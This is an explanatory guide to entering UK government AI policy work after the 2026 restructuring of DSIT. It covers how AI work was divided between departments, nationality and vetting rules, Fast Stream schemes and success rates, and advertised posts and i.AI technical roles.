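# The Civil Service Fast Stream and other ways into UK government AI policy

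## Where AI policy posts are now, and who may hold them

The civil service is the permanent staff of UK central government. Civil servants keep their jobs when ministers change, and they owe each government the same impartial advice. Some work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy, such as what the law should require of companies that build AI, how public services should use it, and what Britain should seek from other countries. Outsiders can enter this work through the Fast Stream, the central graduate programme, which rotates entrants through postings and promotes them faster than usual. Departments also advertise posts to the public, run fixed-term fellowships for technologists, and hire engineers and scientists into their own technical teams.

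From 2023 the main place to work on AI policy was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham abolished it in July 2026, in his first week as prime minister, and its AI work is now split between three departments.

### What AI policy officials do

Most of the job is helping a minister make decisions. An official talks to companies, researchers, regulators and other departments, writes a short paper with the options and a recommendation, and carries out whatever the minister chooses. If the choice needs a new law, officials write instructions for the government's lawyers, who draft the bill, and brief the minister while Parliament debates it. Other officials write strategies, which commit departments to spending and deadlines, or negotiate with foreign governments.

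Some officials have held more than one of these kinds of post. According to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Oli Tao* profile, Tao led policy on AI and copyright at DSIT and is now senior private secretary to the business secretary and the AI minister, managing the AI business that reaches both. Sam Cannicott led the government's Office for AI as a deputy director. According to the Centre's *Sam Cannicott* profile, that team was responsible for the AI Regulation White Paper (a formal statement of the government's proposals) and worked with regulators on a "sandbox", a supervised space for trying out new products. The OECD's *Oliver Jones* page lists Jones as a deputy director for international AI policy who earlier worked on the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park from the prime minister's private office.

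There is plenty of such work at the moment. In an October speech as AI minister, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Kanishka Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and said that AI would be a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must rally behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Policy officials have the job of turning such principles into texts that other governments will sign.

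Building AI tools for government is a different job from policy work. The Government Digital Service (GDS) builds and oversees digital services. Its *About us* page lists AI products for use across government among its responsibilities, and one of its pilots is a chat interface to the GOV.UK website. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a team within GDS, has about 60 people, according to its own *About us* page. They are engineers, designers, delivery staff and a few civil service strategists. They ship software, and most of them rarely see ministers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its researchers test advanced AI models and policy officials then use the findings.

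Every post has a grade, which sets the pay band and, roughly, how much the official settles alone. The list starts above the most junior grades. Duties vary a good deal from team to team, but in a policy team these are typical:

- **Higher Executive Officer (HEO):** drafts briefings and replies to letters from MPs and the public.
- **Senior Executive Officer (SEO):** runs a defined piece of work, such as a public consultation.
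- **Grade 7:** takes charge of one policy question and writes the advice on it to ministers.
- **Grade 6:** manages several teams and settles conflicts between their plans.
- **Senior Civil Service:** answers to ministers for a whole field.

The top grade runs from deputy director through director to director general. Posts near the top can cover a wide range of subjects. As a director general in DSIT, Ollie Ilott covered online harms, AI, quantum technology, engineering biology, robotics and the oversight of AISI, according to London Tech Week's *Ollie Ilot* page (the usual spelling is Ilott).

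### Where DSIT's work went

Rishi Sunak set up DSIT in 2023 to make Britain a science and technology power. According to Claire Penketh of BCS, the computing society, the new Labour government enlarged it in 2024 by moving GDS and i.AI there from the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. In *Machinery of Government*, a statement to the Commons, Starmer (2025) added responsibility for the government's own cyber security, which went to GDS.

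Burnham's government set out the break-up in a fact sheet of 22 July 2026, *Machinery of Government changes*. Two new names in it need explaining. The Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC) houses No 10, a new No 10 North that handles devolution and regional growth, and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister and cabinet. The AI Taskforce is a unit inside OPMC that directs the government's AI strategy. Together with later official pages, the fact sheet gives this map:

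| Former DSIT work | Where it sits now |
|---|---|
| AI strategy and AI adoption in the public sector | Cabinet Office, with the AI Taskforce in OPMC |
| AI Security Institute | OPMC |
| AI policy, data infrastructure, semiconductors, AI adoption in the wider economy | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) |
| Science and innovation | BIST |
| GDS, including i.AI | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) |
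| Cyber security policy, online safety, telecoms | DCMS |

The third row contradicts some early reporting. The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) reported that AI policy was going to the Cabinet Office. But the government's page on the minister, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists "AI policy" in his BIST portfolio and "AI Strategy" in his Cabinet Office one. The official list is the better guide, though it doesn't define either term, and the boundary between them is probably still changing. Adverts from both departments are therefore worth checking for anyone who wants to work on AI regulation.

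The Record reported that cyber security policy went to DCMS, separating it from AI security work for the first time. DCMS's *About us* page supports this, listing cyber resilience among the department's aims. The team that protects government's own systems was already part of GDS and presumably moved with it.

The official papers are unclear about where OPMC ends and the wider Cabinet Office begins. According to the fact sheet, AISI moves "to the Cabinet Office"; according to a press release two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, it moves to OPMC. Both can be right, because OPMC consists largely of Cabinet Office teams. The release also gives the Taskforce the lead on AI adoption across the public sector, while the fact sheet gives the Cabinet Office the lead across the civil service. Corporate services clearly stay outside OPMC's core. A new OneGov Delivery Agency,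 at arm's length within what the fact sheet calls the Cabinet Office family, takes over the Government Recruitment Service and security vetting, which most applicants will deal with. Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, reported that OPMC will oversee the agency.

The Taskforce has an unusual number of leaders. Narayan leads it as minister and attends Cabinet. Lord Vallance, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser who had just left his post as science minister, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, who is the country's most senior civil servant and runs OPMC. In August the government put Ollie Ilott, the director general who had overseen AI in DSIT, in charge of the daily work (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

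In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would step back as the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and as AISI's chief technology officer at the end of the month, for personal reasons. Leung became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, and the government promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course". Narayan was still AI minister on 2 December, when the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) carried his latest announcement.

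### The quarrel over the break-up

The government argues that the new structure carries more authority. Its July press release cited the Covid Vaccines Taskforce as proof that "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" can get extraordinary results. A minister in a single department has to persuade other departments to adopt AI, whereas a unit next to the prime minister can press them. The government also argues in the fact sheet that technology is not a separate sector and that its parts belong with the industries and services they affect.

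Heloise Dunlop argued the opposite in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works. DSIT could consider AI together with other emerging technologies, the infrastructure they need and the government's digital strategy. The AI minister's responsibilities are now split between two departments, neither of which hosts GDS or i.AI. Dunlop doubts that the centre will do better on adoption, since GDS struggled to transform public services when it last sat in the Cabinet Office. Reorganising can also cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new IT, aligned salaries and lost productivity, though this is a general figure and not an estimate for this change.

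The institute supports part of the package. Markson quoted its chief executive, Hannah White, calling the creation of OPMC "long overdue". Dunlop also concedes that DSIT initially lacked clout across government, the weakness Burnham's structure is meant to fix.

The comparison with the Vaccines Taskforce looks weak, because that taskforce had one product to secure, while the AI Taskforce is responsible for growth, public services and overall strategy. The engineers who build much of the government's AI software also work for another secretary of state. Accountability for the AI Taskforce is not especially clear. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*, an analysis by a political monitoring firm, points out that the overlapping lines of accountability between Narayan, Vallance and Romeo leave open who controls the budget, the staff and the final decisions. Narayan attends Cabinet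 without being a full member, and more senior ministers control spending in both of his departments. Before July, a secretary of state with a specialist department was responsible for AI.

For someone planning a career, the main practical effect is that the work is now split between departments. An official in DSIT could previously move from AI regulation to i.AI without leaving the department. The same move now means going from BIST or the Cabinet Office to DCMS.

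### Who may apply

Applicants face three tests, and passing one is little indication that they will pass the others. The Civil Service Nationality Rules set citizenship requirements, immigration law determines whether an applicant has the right to work, and vetting examines the applicant's history.

The civil service nationality rules start from a ban on "aliens", which *Annex A* (2023), the Cabinet Office's full statement of the rules, traces to statutes of 1700 and 1919. An alien here is anyone who is not a British or Commonwealth citizen, an Irish citizen or a British protected person (a small category left over from empire). The Aliens' Employment Act 1955 makes exceptions. The largest is for "relevant Europeans", who include nationals of the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland with status under the EU Settlement Scheme, which protects people who lived in the UK before the end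 of 2020. It also covers some of their relatives, certain Turkish workers, Europeans with a valid application pending, and some Europeans who held other leave to remain by the end of 2020.

Those groups may hold non-reserved posts. Reserved posts are only for UK nationals, because they require special allegiance to the state. Every job in the security and intelligence services is automatically reserved. Elsewhere, a minister may reserve a post only if the minister considers it necessary and the post falls into a listed category, such as access to intelligence, access to information whose misuse might damage national security, or decisions about immigration. Reservation there depends on the post rather than the department, so a job that involves reading intelligence on foreign AI programmes could easily be reserved, while one on AI and copyright probably would not be.

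The Foreign Office is stricter. Its home civil service and Diplomatic Service posts require British citizenship and at least two years of UK residence in the previous ten. The residence rule has exceptions for people who were abroad on official service or with family who were.

The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service recruitment* guidance estimates that about 75% of civil service posts are non-reserved. That figure covers the whole service, including benefit offices and tax centres, and nobody has published one for AI policy. The share may well be lower in AISI and the strategy team, because they are now at the centre of government, close to national security work.

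An alien outside the European exception can hold a post in the UK only under an aliens' certificate. A department can issue one for a named person, with the consent of the Minister for the Civil Service, if no suitably qualified UK national is available or if the candidate has exceptional qualifications or experience. It can also issue one for a class of work in which qualified UK nationals are scarce. A certificate lasts five years, and the department may renew it if the same conditions still hold. Each year the Cabinet Office gives Parliament a list of the certificates in force. The "exceptional qualifications" ground could in principle suit a leading machine learning researcher, but a certificate cannot be used for a reserved post.

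The second test is the right to work in the UK. British and Irish citizens have it automatically, as do people with settled status or indefinite leave to remain. Others need a visa. Some visas allow almost any job, but the Skilled Worker visa requires a job offer, a certificate of sponsorship from the employer, and a salary that meets a threshold. Even then, the Home Office may refuse the visa, according to the Civil Service Fast Stream's *Nationality Requirements* page. Sponsored applicants must also still meet the nationality rules. Departments differ in their willingness to sponsor, and junior salaries can fall below the threshold, as the Fast Stream's starting salary does.

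Vetting comes last, usually after a provisional offer. All civil servants go through a basic check of identity, work history and criminal record. Regular access to secret material requires Security Check (SC) clearance, for which vetting staff normally look for several years of UK residence. They do so because they need records to examine, not because of the applicant's nationality, and someone who has lived abroad may have too few records they can reach. In its nationality rules, the Cabinet Office similarly warns Foreign Office applicants that a lack of background information may prevent clearance.

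### Five applicants

The table applies the first two tests to five people. The results follow the nationality rules and the Cabinet Office's *Flowchart for checking eligibility* (2021). The table leaves out vetting because it depends on where each person has lived.

| Applicant | Non-reserved post | Reserved post | Right to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish citizen | Eligible | Not eligible | Yes, with no visa |
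| Indian citizen on a time-limited visa | Eligible | Not eligible | Only on the visa's terms and until it expires |
| German with settled status | Eligible | Not eligible | Yes, without limit |
| American with indefinite leave to remain | Not eligible without a certificate or a qualifying family tie | Not eligible | Yes, without limit |
| British-American dual national | Eligible | Eligible, unless the post has extra requirements | Yes |

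Of the four applicants who face some barrier, the Irish citizen has the simplest position. Immigration law is no obstacle, and only reserved posts, a quarter of the service, are closed. The flowchart includes an exception under transitional rules from 1996, but it is unlikely to help a new entrant. An Irish applicant who has always lived in Dublin may still find it hard to get a non-reserved post that needs SC clearance.

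An Indian citizen meets the nationality requirement for non-reserved posts because India is in the Commonwealth, but also needs a visa that allows them to take the job. A Graduate visa, available to overseas students after a UK degree, lets them start without a sponsor, but they will need another basis for staying when it runs out. Someone on a Skilled Worker visa with a private company needs the department to take over the sponsorship before they change jobs. If the department declines, they cannot take up the post, even though they are eligible under the nationality rules.

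With settled status, the German passes both tests for a non-reserved post. German nationality alone would not be enough. A second German, who first moved to London in 2023 on a Skilled Worker visa, has a right to work but is outside the settlement scheme, so the flowchart ends at "not eligible to join Civil Service". An Indian colleague on the same visa could apply. The difference comes from the 1955 Act's definition of an alien, not from skills or length of residence.

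The American is still an alien under the nationality rules, even after twenty years in Britain and with all the records that vetting staff could want. Indefinite leave to remain does not change this, although it allows a person to work for nearly any employer in the country for life. Marriage to a British citizen does not normally help. A qualifying family tie to an EEA or Swiss national can, and so can a certificate, but becoming a British citizen is more dependable and also makes reserved posts possible.

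A person with British and another nationality counts as a UK national, and one qualifying nationality is enough for most posts. For some reserved posts, departments may add conditions on residence or a parent's nationality, and a second nationality can matter. A British-American who grew up in Ohio and moved to London last spring could meet the nationality rules for a reserved post in the AI Taskforce and need no visa, but still fail to get the security clearance the job requires.

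## The Fast Stream, from application to an AI posting

The Fast Stream brings in several hundred people a year at HEO level and usually gets them to Grade 7 in about three years. That speed is the main attraction, because Grade 7s write the advice that ministers read. The main drawback is that entrants cannot choose their department or role. Someone who joins to work on AI regulation may well spend the first year on prisons or driving licences.

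### Applying

Applicants choose schemes rather than specific jobs. Each of the 18 schemes belongs to a profession, which is a group of staff across the civil service who do the same kind of work, such as policy or digital. Applicants can currently choose up to three schemes, according to *Find the right schemes for you* on the government's Civil Service Careers site, and they rank their choices in order of preference. The Houses of Parliament graduate scheme counts towards the three, although it is outside the civil service. Some sources still give the limit as four, which was the rule for the 2025 intake according to the Cabinet Office's *Fast Stream Annual Report 2025*. That year, 72,691 applicants made 251,344 choices, about 3.5 each.

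Applications opened at midday on 8 October 2026 for people who will start in autumn 2027. The previous window lasted four weeks, from 9 October to 6 November 2025, according to Civil Service Careers' *Understanding the application process*. If this year's was about as long, it has closed, and new applicants will probably have to wait until October 2027 to apply.

A lower second-class degree (a 2:2) is enough for most schemes. Digital and Cyber Security accept one in any subject, according to *Shaping the future Fast Stream* (2026), a post on the former Central Digital and Data Office's blog. The analytical schemes and Science and Engineering have stricter degree requirements, according to the Institute for Government's *Civil service fast stream*, so their applicants need to check both class and subject. Serving civil servants can apply for most schemes without a degree, but in 2025 the Fast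 Stream recommended 0.6% of internal applicants for appointment, compared with 1.1% of external ones.

The Fast Stream is a poor route for anyone who needs a visa sponsor, because its starting salary is below the Skilled Worker threshold and its guidance does not guarantee sponsored applicants a visa. A Graduate visa avoids the problem at first, but most expire before a three-year programme ends.

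### Schemes that suit AI policy

Government Policy is the Fast Stream's largest scheme and the closest match to the work of advising ministers, running consultations and writing strategies. It dates from 2024, when the Fast Stream split its Generalist scheme into Government Policy and Operational Delivery.

The Digital scheme trains people for teams that build and run services. Its roles include delivery manager, business analyst and user researcher, and Civil Service Careers lists two more from 2026, software developer and data scientist. The site labels both "non technical", presumably by mistake. A data scientist on this scheme could plausibly end up in GDS or i.AI, but would rarely write advice for a minister. The Cyber Security scheme overlaps with AI security in subject matter but is very small.

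Government Science and Engineering's *Applications are now open for Science and Engineering Fast Stream 2026* (2025) is aimed at graduates who want to use a scientific background to influence decisions and policy. In principle that suits AI well, though the scheme covers every science the government uses. The analytical schemes train economists, statisticians, social researchers and operational researchers, who use mathematical models to compare courses of action. In an AI team, an analyst might estimate how many jobs a technology will affect or what a proposed rule would cost companies. A policy official would then include the estimate in their advice.

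The table uses data on the 2025 intake from the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Fast Stream* (2025). The official success rate is the number of people recommended divided by the number who ranked the scheme first. The last column instead divides the number recommended by the number who named the scheme at all.

| Scheme | Recommended | First-choice applications | Official success rate | Share of all who named it |
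|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Policy | 217 | 10,315 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Digital | 58 | 6,047 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Cyber Security | 12 | 7,386 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Science and Engineering | 38 | 3,046 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Operational Research | 46 | 708 | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Statistics | 47 | 1,057 | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Economics | 50 | 1,164 | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| Social Research | 21 | 3,487 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| All schemes | 754 | 72,691 | 1.0% | n/a |

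These rates can change a lot in a year. In 2024 the rate was 3.7% for Government Policy and 3.9% for Science and Engineering, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Fast Stream Recruitment Data 2024* (2024). First-choice applications for Science and Engineering then more than doubled while the scheme shrank. On 24 September 2026 the Cabinet Office published figures for the 2026 intake in *Civil Service Fast Stream* (2026), which are worth checking before ranking schemes.

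### The tests

Everyone starts with two online tests, described on Civil Service Careers' *Online tests* page. The tests have no time limit but take about 90 minutes in total, and candidates have seven days to finish them. In the first, candidates watch 12 workplace scenarios on video and rate possible responses from "counterproductive" to "effective". In the published example, another department keeps booking IT equipment that the candidate's team shares. An effective response is to talk to the other manager and pass on a contact who has idle equipment, while telling colleagues to book as much time as possible is counterproductive.

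The second test is a case study. Candidates read seven pieces of background, then pick the best and worst of four responses to each of 24 situations as the circumstances change. The Fast Stream sets its final pass marks after applications close, so a score that was good enough one year may fail the next. It warns that even people with very positive feedback may not get through. Candidates for some schemes also answer extra questions before the next stage, again with a seven-day limit, according to Newcastle University's *Fast Stream* careers page.

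The assessment centre is a half-day online with three exercises:

- **Written Advice Exercise:** the candidate advises a department's senior team on the implications of a new proposal.
- **Stakeholder Communication Exercise:** after 35 minutes of reading, the candidate spends 30 minutes answering questions from a line manager, played by an assessor.
- **Personal Development Conversation:** a 30-minute interview about the candidate's strengths, weaknesses and motivation.

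The worked example in Civil Service Careers' *Stakeholder Communication Exercise* gives a good idea of the level. The candidate works for an imaginary Department for Intergenerational Fairness, which is considering floating homes, flats above railway lines and housing in disused tube stations. The papers include a minister's speech, a charity's objections and some unfavourable polling. The manager then asks how to reassure the critics, handle the press and improve the plan, and may add a problem that was not in the papers. Towards the end, the candidate has to say honestly how the meeting went. Candidates don't need to know anything about housing. The guidance suggests practising on an obscure policy from another English-speaking country, which is sensible because the exercise mostly tests how fast a person can understand something new.

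Assessors mark candidates under four headings: Think, Relate, Adapt and Strive. According to Civil Service Careers' *Fast Stream Assessment Centre guide*, a different assessor marks each exercise and knows only the candidate's name. Assessors compare candidates with a fixed standard, not with each other. The Fast Stream seems to keep to this standard even when too few candidates meet it to fill the vacancies. In 2025 the diplomatic schemes had 40 vacancies and nearly 14,000 first-choice applicants, and the Fast Stream recommended 28 people.

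Most schemes then hold a final selection board, where the profession itself tests candidates. The analytical schemes and Science and Engineering all have one, but Government Policy and Digital do not. The official guidance on Cyber Security is inconsistent. Civil Service Careers' *Final Selection Board* page says the scheme has no board, but its page on what follows the assessment centre lists the scheme among those that have one, so candidates should go by their invitation.

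The standard exercises do not test technical knowledge, so a person can reach the Government Policy scheme, and from there an AI team, on the strength of judgement, clear writing and good conversation. This is encouraging for a history graduate, but a machine learning graduate gets little chance to show what they know unless they choose a scheme with a board.

### A mathematician's choice

One hypothetical applicant is a British student in the final year of a mathematics and statistics degree at a Russell Group university (one of a group of large research universities). The student expects a first-class degree, meets the entry requirements for Operational Research and Statistics, and wants to advise ministers on AI regulation.

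The official success rates were 6.5% for Operational Research and 2.1% for Government Policy, but the two schemes drew very different applicants. Operational Research has stricter degree requirements, so the 708 people who ranked it first were mostly quantitative graduates like the student. The 10,315 who ranked Government Policy first could have a 2:2 in any subject. The student may be a middling candidate in the first group and a strong one in the second, in which case their own chances in the two schemes would differ much less than the official rates do, and might not differ at all.

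The official rate is also flawed because some of the 46 people recommended for Operational Research may have ranked it second or third, but the denominator leaves out everyone else who did. More than 4,000 people listed the scheme among their choices.

The student also cannot adjust the rate by multiplying in personal advantages. Across all schemes, 1.9% of applicants from Russell Group universities other than Oxford and Cambridge succeeded, against 4.7% from those two and 0.4% from everywhere else. Operational Research applicants probably already came disproportionately from Russell Group universities, so doubling the 6.5% to reflect that advantage would count it twice. A science or mathematics degree made almost no difference overall (1.1% against 1.0% for other subjects). Adding up the rates for three schemes is also wrong, because all three applications depend on largely the same tests,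 and poor results can make them all fail.

For this student the sensible order is Government Policy, then Operational Research, then Statistics. Government Policy leads most directly to the work the student wants, and the other two make use of the degree. Operational Research would be the better first choice for someone who would be just as happy building models. Digital would be a good third choice for a student who codes well and likes the data scientist role. Cyber Security would probably be a wasted choice. Even with a good list, the student's chance of success is likely to be a few per cent, so applying only to the Fast Stream would be unwise.

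### Postings

Successful candidates go through security and other pre-employment checks before they start in September or October. Departments bid for fast streamers, and a Cabinet Office team called Fast Stream and Emerging Talent (FSET) then matches people to the roles on offer. Fast streamers can express a preference for a kind of work but cannot insist on it.

Most postings now last a year. An earlier version of the programme had four six-month postings followed by two of a year, according to the Institute for Government. A year is long enough to learn something about AI, but longer postings mean fewer chances to join an AI team. If, for illustration, one posting in thirty were on AI and FSET allocated postings at random, a fast streamer with three postings would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one on AI. Stating a preference should improve those odds, and joining a scheme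 such as Digital might, but neither is certain to. Some AI posts will also be closed to fast streamers who lack the required nationality or clearance.

Location is another constraint, because postings are all over the country and fast streamers must in principle be ready to move between them, with some help towards the costs. Civil Service Careers' *Starting on the Fast Stream* page plays this down, saying that only "some individuals" may need to move, "on occasion". Regional pilots in Darlington, Yorkshire, the West Midlands and Scotland keep all of a participant's postings in one region. They suit people with families or mortgages, but could hinder someone set on AI policy, since a single region may have few or no AI posts.

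At the end of the programme, fast streamers have to move into a lasting post. Their contract is permanent from the start, so they stay employed when the postings end, but it does not guarantee them a Grade 7 job in a subject they choose. In *Retention and reward for the Fast Stream*, the FDA, the union that represents fast streamers, complains of uncertainty at this stage. For many people who want to work on AI, this will be their first chance to choose their subject, by applying for a vacancy in BIST, the Cabinet Office or DCMS. By then they should know how to brief a minister, and they will have colleagues in several departments who can tell them which teams are hiring.

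### Pay and early exit

In 2025-26 fast streamers earned £31,554 in their first year and £40,098 in their fourth. The recruitment site advertised the same starting salary to the 2026 intake, with an "earning potential" of £45,000 to £55,000 on completion (Civil Service Careers' *The Civil Service Fast Stream*). Pay has risen after several rounds of talks between the Cabinet Office and the FDA, and after fast streamers voted for industrial action for the first time. They still earn less than other civil servants at the same grade.

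This gives them a reason to leave early. A fast streamer in the second year may see an SEO vacancy that pays more, and can take it without leaving the civil service. The FDA objects that people who do so miss the range of experience and the leadership posts that the programme exists to provide. That is a fair complaint from the employer's side, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to work on AI. An SEO post in an AI regulation team offers that person both better pay and the right subject, though the route to Grade 7 is slower and less certain.

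The best-known figure on early exit comes from the Institute for Government's *How to reform the civil service fast stream*, which draws on almost 600 survey responses and a series of focus groups. Participants included current and former fast streamers and prospective applicants. The FDA's summary of the study treats early departure as too common and reports that 36% of former fast streamers had gone to a different civil service job. This figure can't be read as a drop-out rate, because the union's wording does not make clear whether it covers everyone who has left the programme or only those who left before the end, and people who complete the programme also move to other civil service posts. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer the survey. The figure is compatible with a serious retention problem, but it can't show how large the problem is.

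The study's main argument is that the Fast Stream's aims of developing future leaders, filling gaps in departments and training specialists conflict with one another. Since 2024 the programme has tied its schemes more closely to the professions. The Institute for Government welcomes this, but points out that professional training for a large graduate intake needs different recruitment and teaching from that for a small group of future leaders. It wants the Fast Stream to be explicitly a leadership programme, with a smaller annual intake.

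Several of its recommendations would help people who want to work on AI. Departments would have to describe a posting when they bid for a fast streamer, which would make it easier for FSET to match people to subjects. Every fast streamer would have a mentor at deputy director level and go on a secondment, which could presumably be to an AI company or a research body. Pay would be at least the median for the grade, and fast streamers would no longer be expected to relocate. The institute also wants figures on who fails at each stage. The published data show that 1.3% of white applicants and 0.7% of ethnic minority applicants succeeded in 2025, but not at which stage the gap arises.

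A smaller leadership programme would offer the same people fewer places and weaken the case for recruiting data scientists and software developers through it. In response, the institute proposes advertising all civil service jobs externally by default and publicising other graduate posts better. That would work only if departments created such posts for junior technical staff.

The government has not adopted the institute's plan. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office announced a "rapid review" of the Fast Stream's recruitment, training and deployment around the country, as part of Antonia Romeo's wider reform of the civil service. The announcement called the programme one of the country's most highly rated graduate schemes and did not commit the government to smaller intakes or higher pay. When applications opened in October, candidates still could not choose their department or role. But successful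 candidates will not start until autumn 2027, and by then the review could have changed how FSET posts them.

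## Advertised posts, fellowships and technical teams

People usually join an AI policy team by applying for a post advertised on Civil Service Jobs, the government's recruitment site. Unlike fast streamers, they know the subject and the pay before they apply, and those with enough experience can start at SEO, Grade 7 or above. Engineers and established experts have several other ways in. Most of these pay more or take less of the applicant's time, but they usually last for a fixed period and often involve little policy work.

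### How a competition works

Departments have to appoint on merit, after fair and open competition. They publish the criteria for a post and choose whoever meets them best, so knowing the minister or the head of the team shouldn't help a candidate. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, sets these principles and hears complaints from candidates who have already complained to the department and are unhappy with its reply.

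Panels assess candidates under the Success Profiles framework, which has five elements. Experience is what a person has done. Behaviours are ways of working, such as "Delivering at Pace", which candidates demonstrate with past examples. Strengths are things a person does well and enjoys, and panels test them with short questions that are hard to rehearse. Abilities are aptitudes, often measured by a test. Technical skills are those specific to a profession, such as software engineering.

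Each advert lists the elements on which candidates will be assessed. DSIT's 2026 adverts for AI policy advisers listed behaviours, strengths and experience. The advert for an AI engineer at 10DS, the data science team in 10 Downing Street, listed technical skills instead of strengths.

Selection usually has two stages. Staff first score the written applications to decide whom to interview, a step called the sift. Shortlisted candidates then have an interview, sometimes with a presentation or a test.

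### One advert, criterion by criterion

In June 2026, a month before its abolition, DSIT was recruiting for its AI and Society team, which worked on AI harms, copyright, deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated content. DSIT's *Policy Advisor* advert offered a salary of £36,735 to £43,020, which suggests HEO grade. New entrants could expect the minimum, which is about £5,000 more than a fast streamer's starting salary.

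The advert covered two roles. One was in AI assurance, the tools and checks that help people decide whether to trust an AI system. The other involved organising consultations and meetings with industry. Candidates could state a preference, but DSIT made the final choice.

DSIT set four essential criteria. The right-hand column suggests evidence for each.

| Essential criterion | Evidence that would meet it |
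|---|---|
| Analytical and problem-solving skills | A complicated question the applicant broke down, the evidence they gathered and the recommendation they made |
| Stakeholder engagement | A working relationship with another organisation, ideally one with different aims, and what came of it |
| Communication | A briefing, report or letter the applicant drafted, who read it and what they did next |
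| Working at pace | A period of clashing deadlines, how the applicant chose between them and what they delivered |

None of these four criteria mentions AI. The desirable criteria were an interest in AI, digital technology, intellectual property or the creative industries, experience of consultations or programme management, and a basic understanding of Parliament. Someone who had run a consultation on water bills could therefore outscore a machine learning researcher whose application was mainly about models. The researcher would do better to describe a project such as an audit of a hospital's diagnostic software, including the problem, the doctors who disagreed about it, the report and the deadline. That could provide evidence for all four criteria.

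The personal statement had to cover seven criteria and the applicant's reasons for applying in 750 words, or about 94 words each if divided equally. Most applicants should probably give the essential criteria far more than that and cover the desirable ones in a sentence or two.

Many applicants take a risk by relying on the CV for evidence that didn't fit in the statement. DSIT warned that it would sift on the statement alone if it received many applications, and it did not score the CV for a similar post in September, *AI Industry Opportunities Advisor*.

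At interview, candidates for the AI and Society post had to give a presentation and answer questions about their strengths and two behaviours, Making Effective Decisions and Working Together. A good example for Making Effective Decisions is a real choice the candidate made with incomplete information, where they can explain their reasoning and the result. Many candidates structure such examples as situation, task, action and result (STAR).

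DSIT kept a reserve list for 12 months, from which it could fill similar posts without a new competition. It could also offer a candidate who narrowly missed out a job at a lower grade. It gave feedback only to people who reached an interview or assessment.

These competitions continued after the break-up, at first under DSIT's name. One from September, for an *AI Industry Opportunities Senior Advisor*, offered £44,620 to £52,090. The successful candidate would follow the UK's AI companies, build relationships with them and advise ministers on how to support them. DSIT told candidates only that the post would "ultimately be in one of the new departments", probably BIST, given how the government divided the work. Knowledge of AI was again desirable but not essential, and DSIT again ruled out visa sponsorship, although it held a licence to sponsor some roles.

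Outsiders can also compete for much more senior jobs. *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (Dunton, 2026) describes a July campaign to recruit someone to coordinate and track departments' use of AI.

### Using AI in an application

DSIT and the Cabinet Office set the same rule on applicants' use of AI in their 2026 job adverts. Applicants may use AI as "a useful tool", but every example must be true and come from their own experience. Presenting AI-generated ideas or experiences as one's own counts as plagiarism. The department may then withdraw the application, and an applicant who is already a civil servant may face disciplinary action.

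Under this rule, asking a chatbot to cut a 900-word statement to 750 seems acceptable if the applicant checks the result, but asking it to invent an example of working at pace clearly isn't. A less obvious danger is that the chatbot exaggerates, for example by changing "helped with the consultation" to "led the consultation". The statement is then false even if the applicant didn't notice the change.

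For the posts advertised in September, DSIT sent candidates the behaviour questions before the interview, so its adverts had a further rule against "AI written answers without any human oversight". Reciting an AI-written answer after editing it would comply with the literal wording, but it would be a poor plan, since the panel was looking for the candidate's own work and could ask follow-up questions the candidate had not seen. DSIT also told candidates to keep the questions confidential, and pasting them into a public chatbot could well count as sharing them.

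### Building tools at i.AI

i.AI began in November 2023 at the centre of government, and its former GOV.UK page, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, records that it joined GDS in January 2025. It presumably followed GDS to DCMS in July 2026, although the *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet does not name it. Its staff have been through this before. According to *Head of Operations*, an earlier i.AI advert, the successful candidate would start as a Cabinet Office employee and then move to DSIT with the team.

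i.AI has hired most of its staff from outside the civil service. Its engineers build prototypes, test them for accuracy, cost and fairness, and turn the successful ones into products. In *Applied AI Engineer*, an advert from spring 2026, i.AI offered 24-month contracts, with most salaries between £85,000 and £145,000. Candidates could face up to five stages: a short conversation, a take-home technical test, an interview about the test, an interview with the wider team and a final one with senior staff.

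These salaries are far above normal civil service pay because they include a large technical allowance. An engineer at the lowest advertised level gets a base salary of £44,195 and an allowance of at least £40,805. That base is lower than the £47,355 to £52,090 that *Senior Talent Partner* advertised for an i.AI recruiter at SEO grade, also on a 24-month contract. At the top level, the allowance is slightly more than half of the £145,000 total.

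The employer pays a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary, which excludes the allowance. An i.AI engineer on £145,000 in total has a base salary of £71,525, so the contribution is about £20,700, or 14% of total pay. If the allowance counted, the contribution would be about £42,000.

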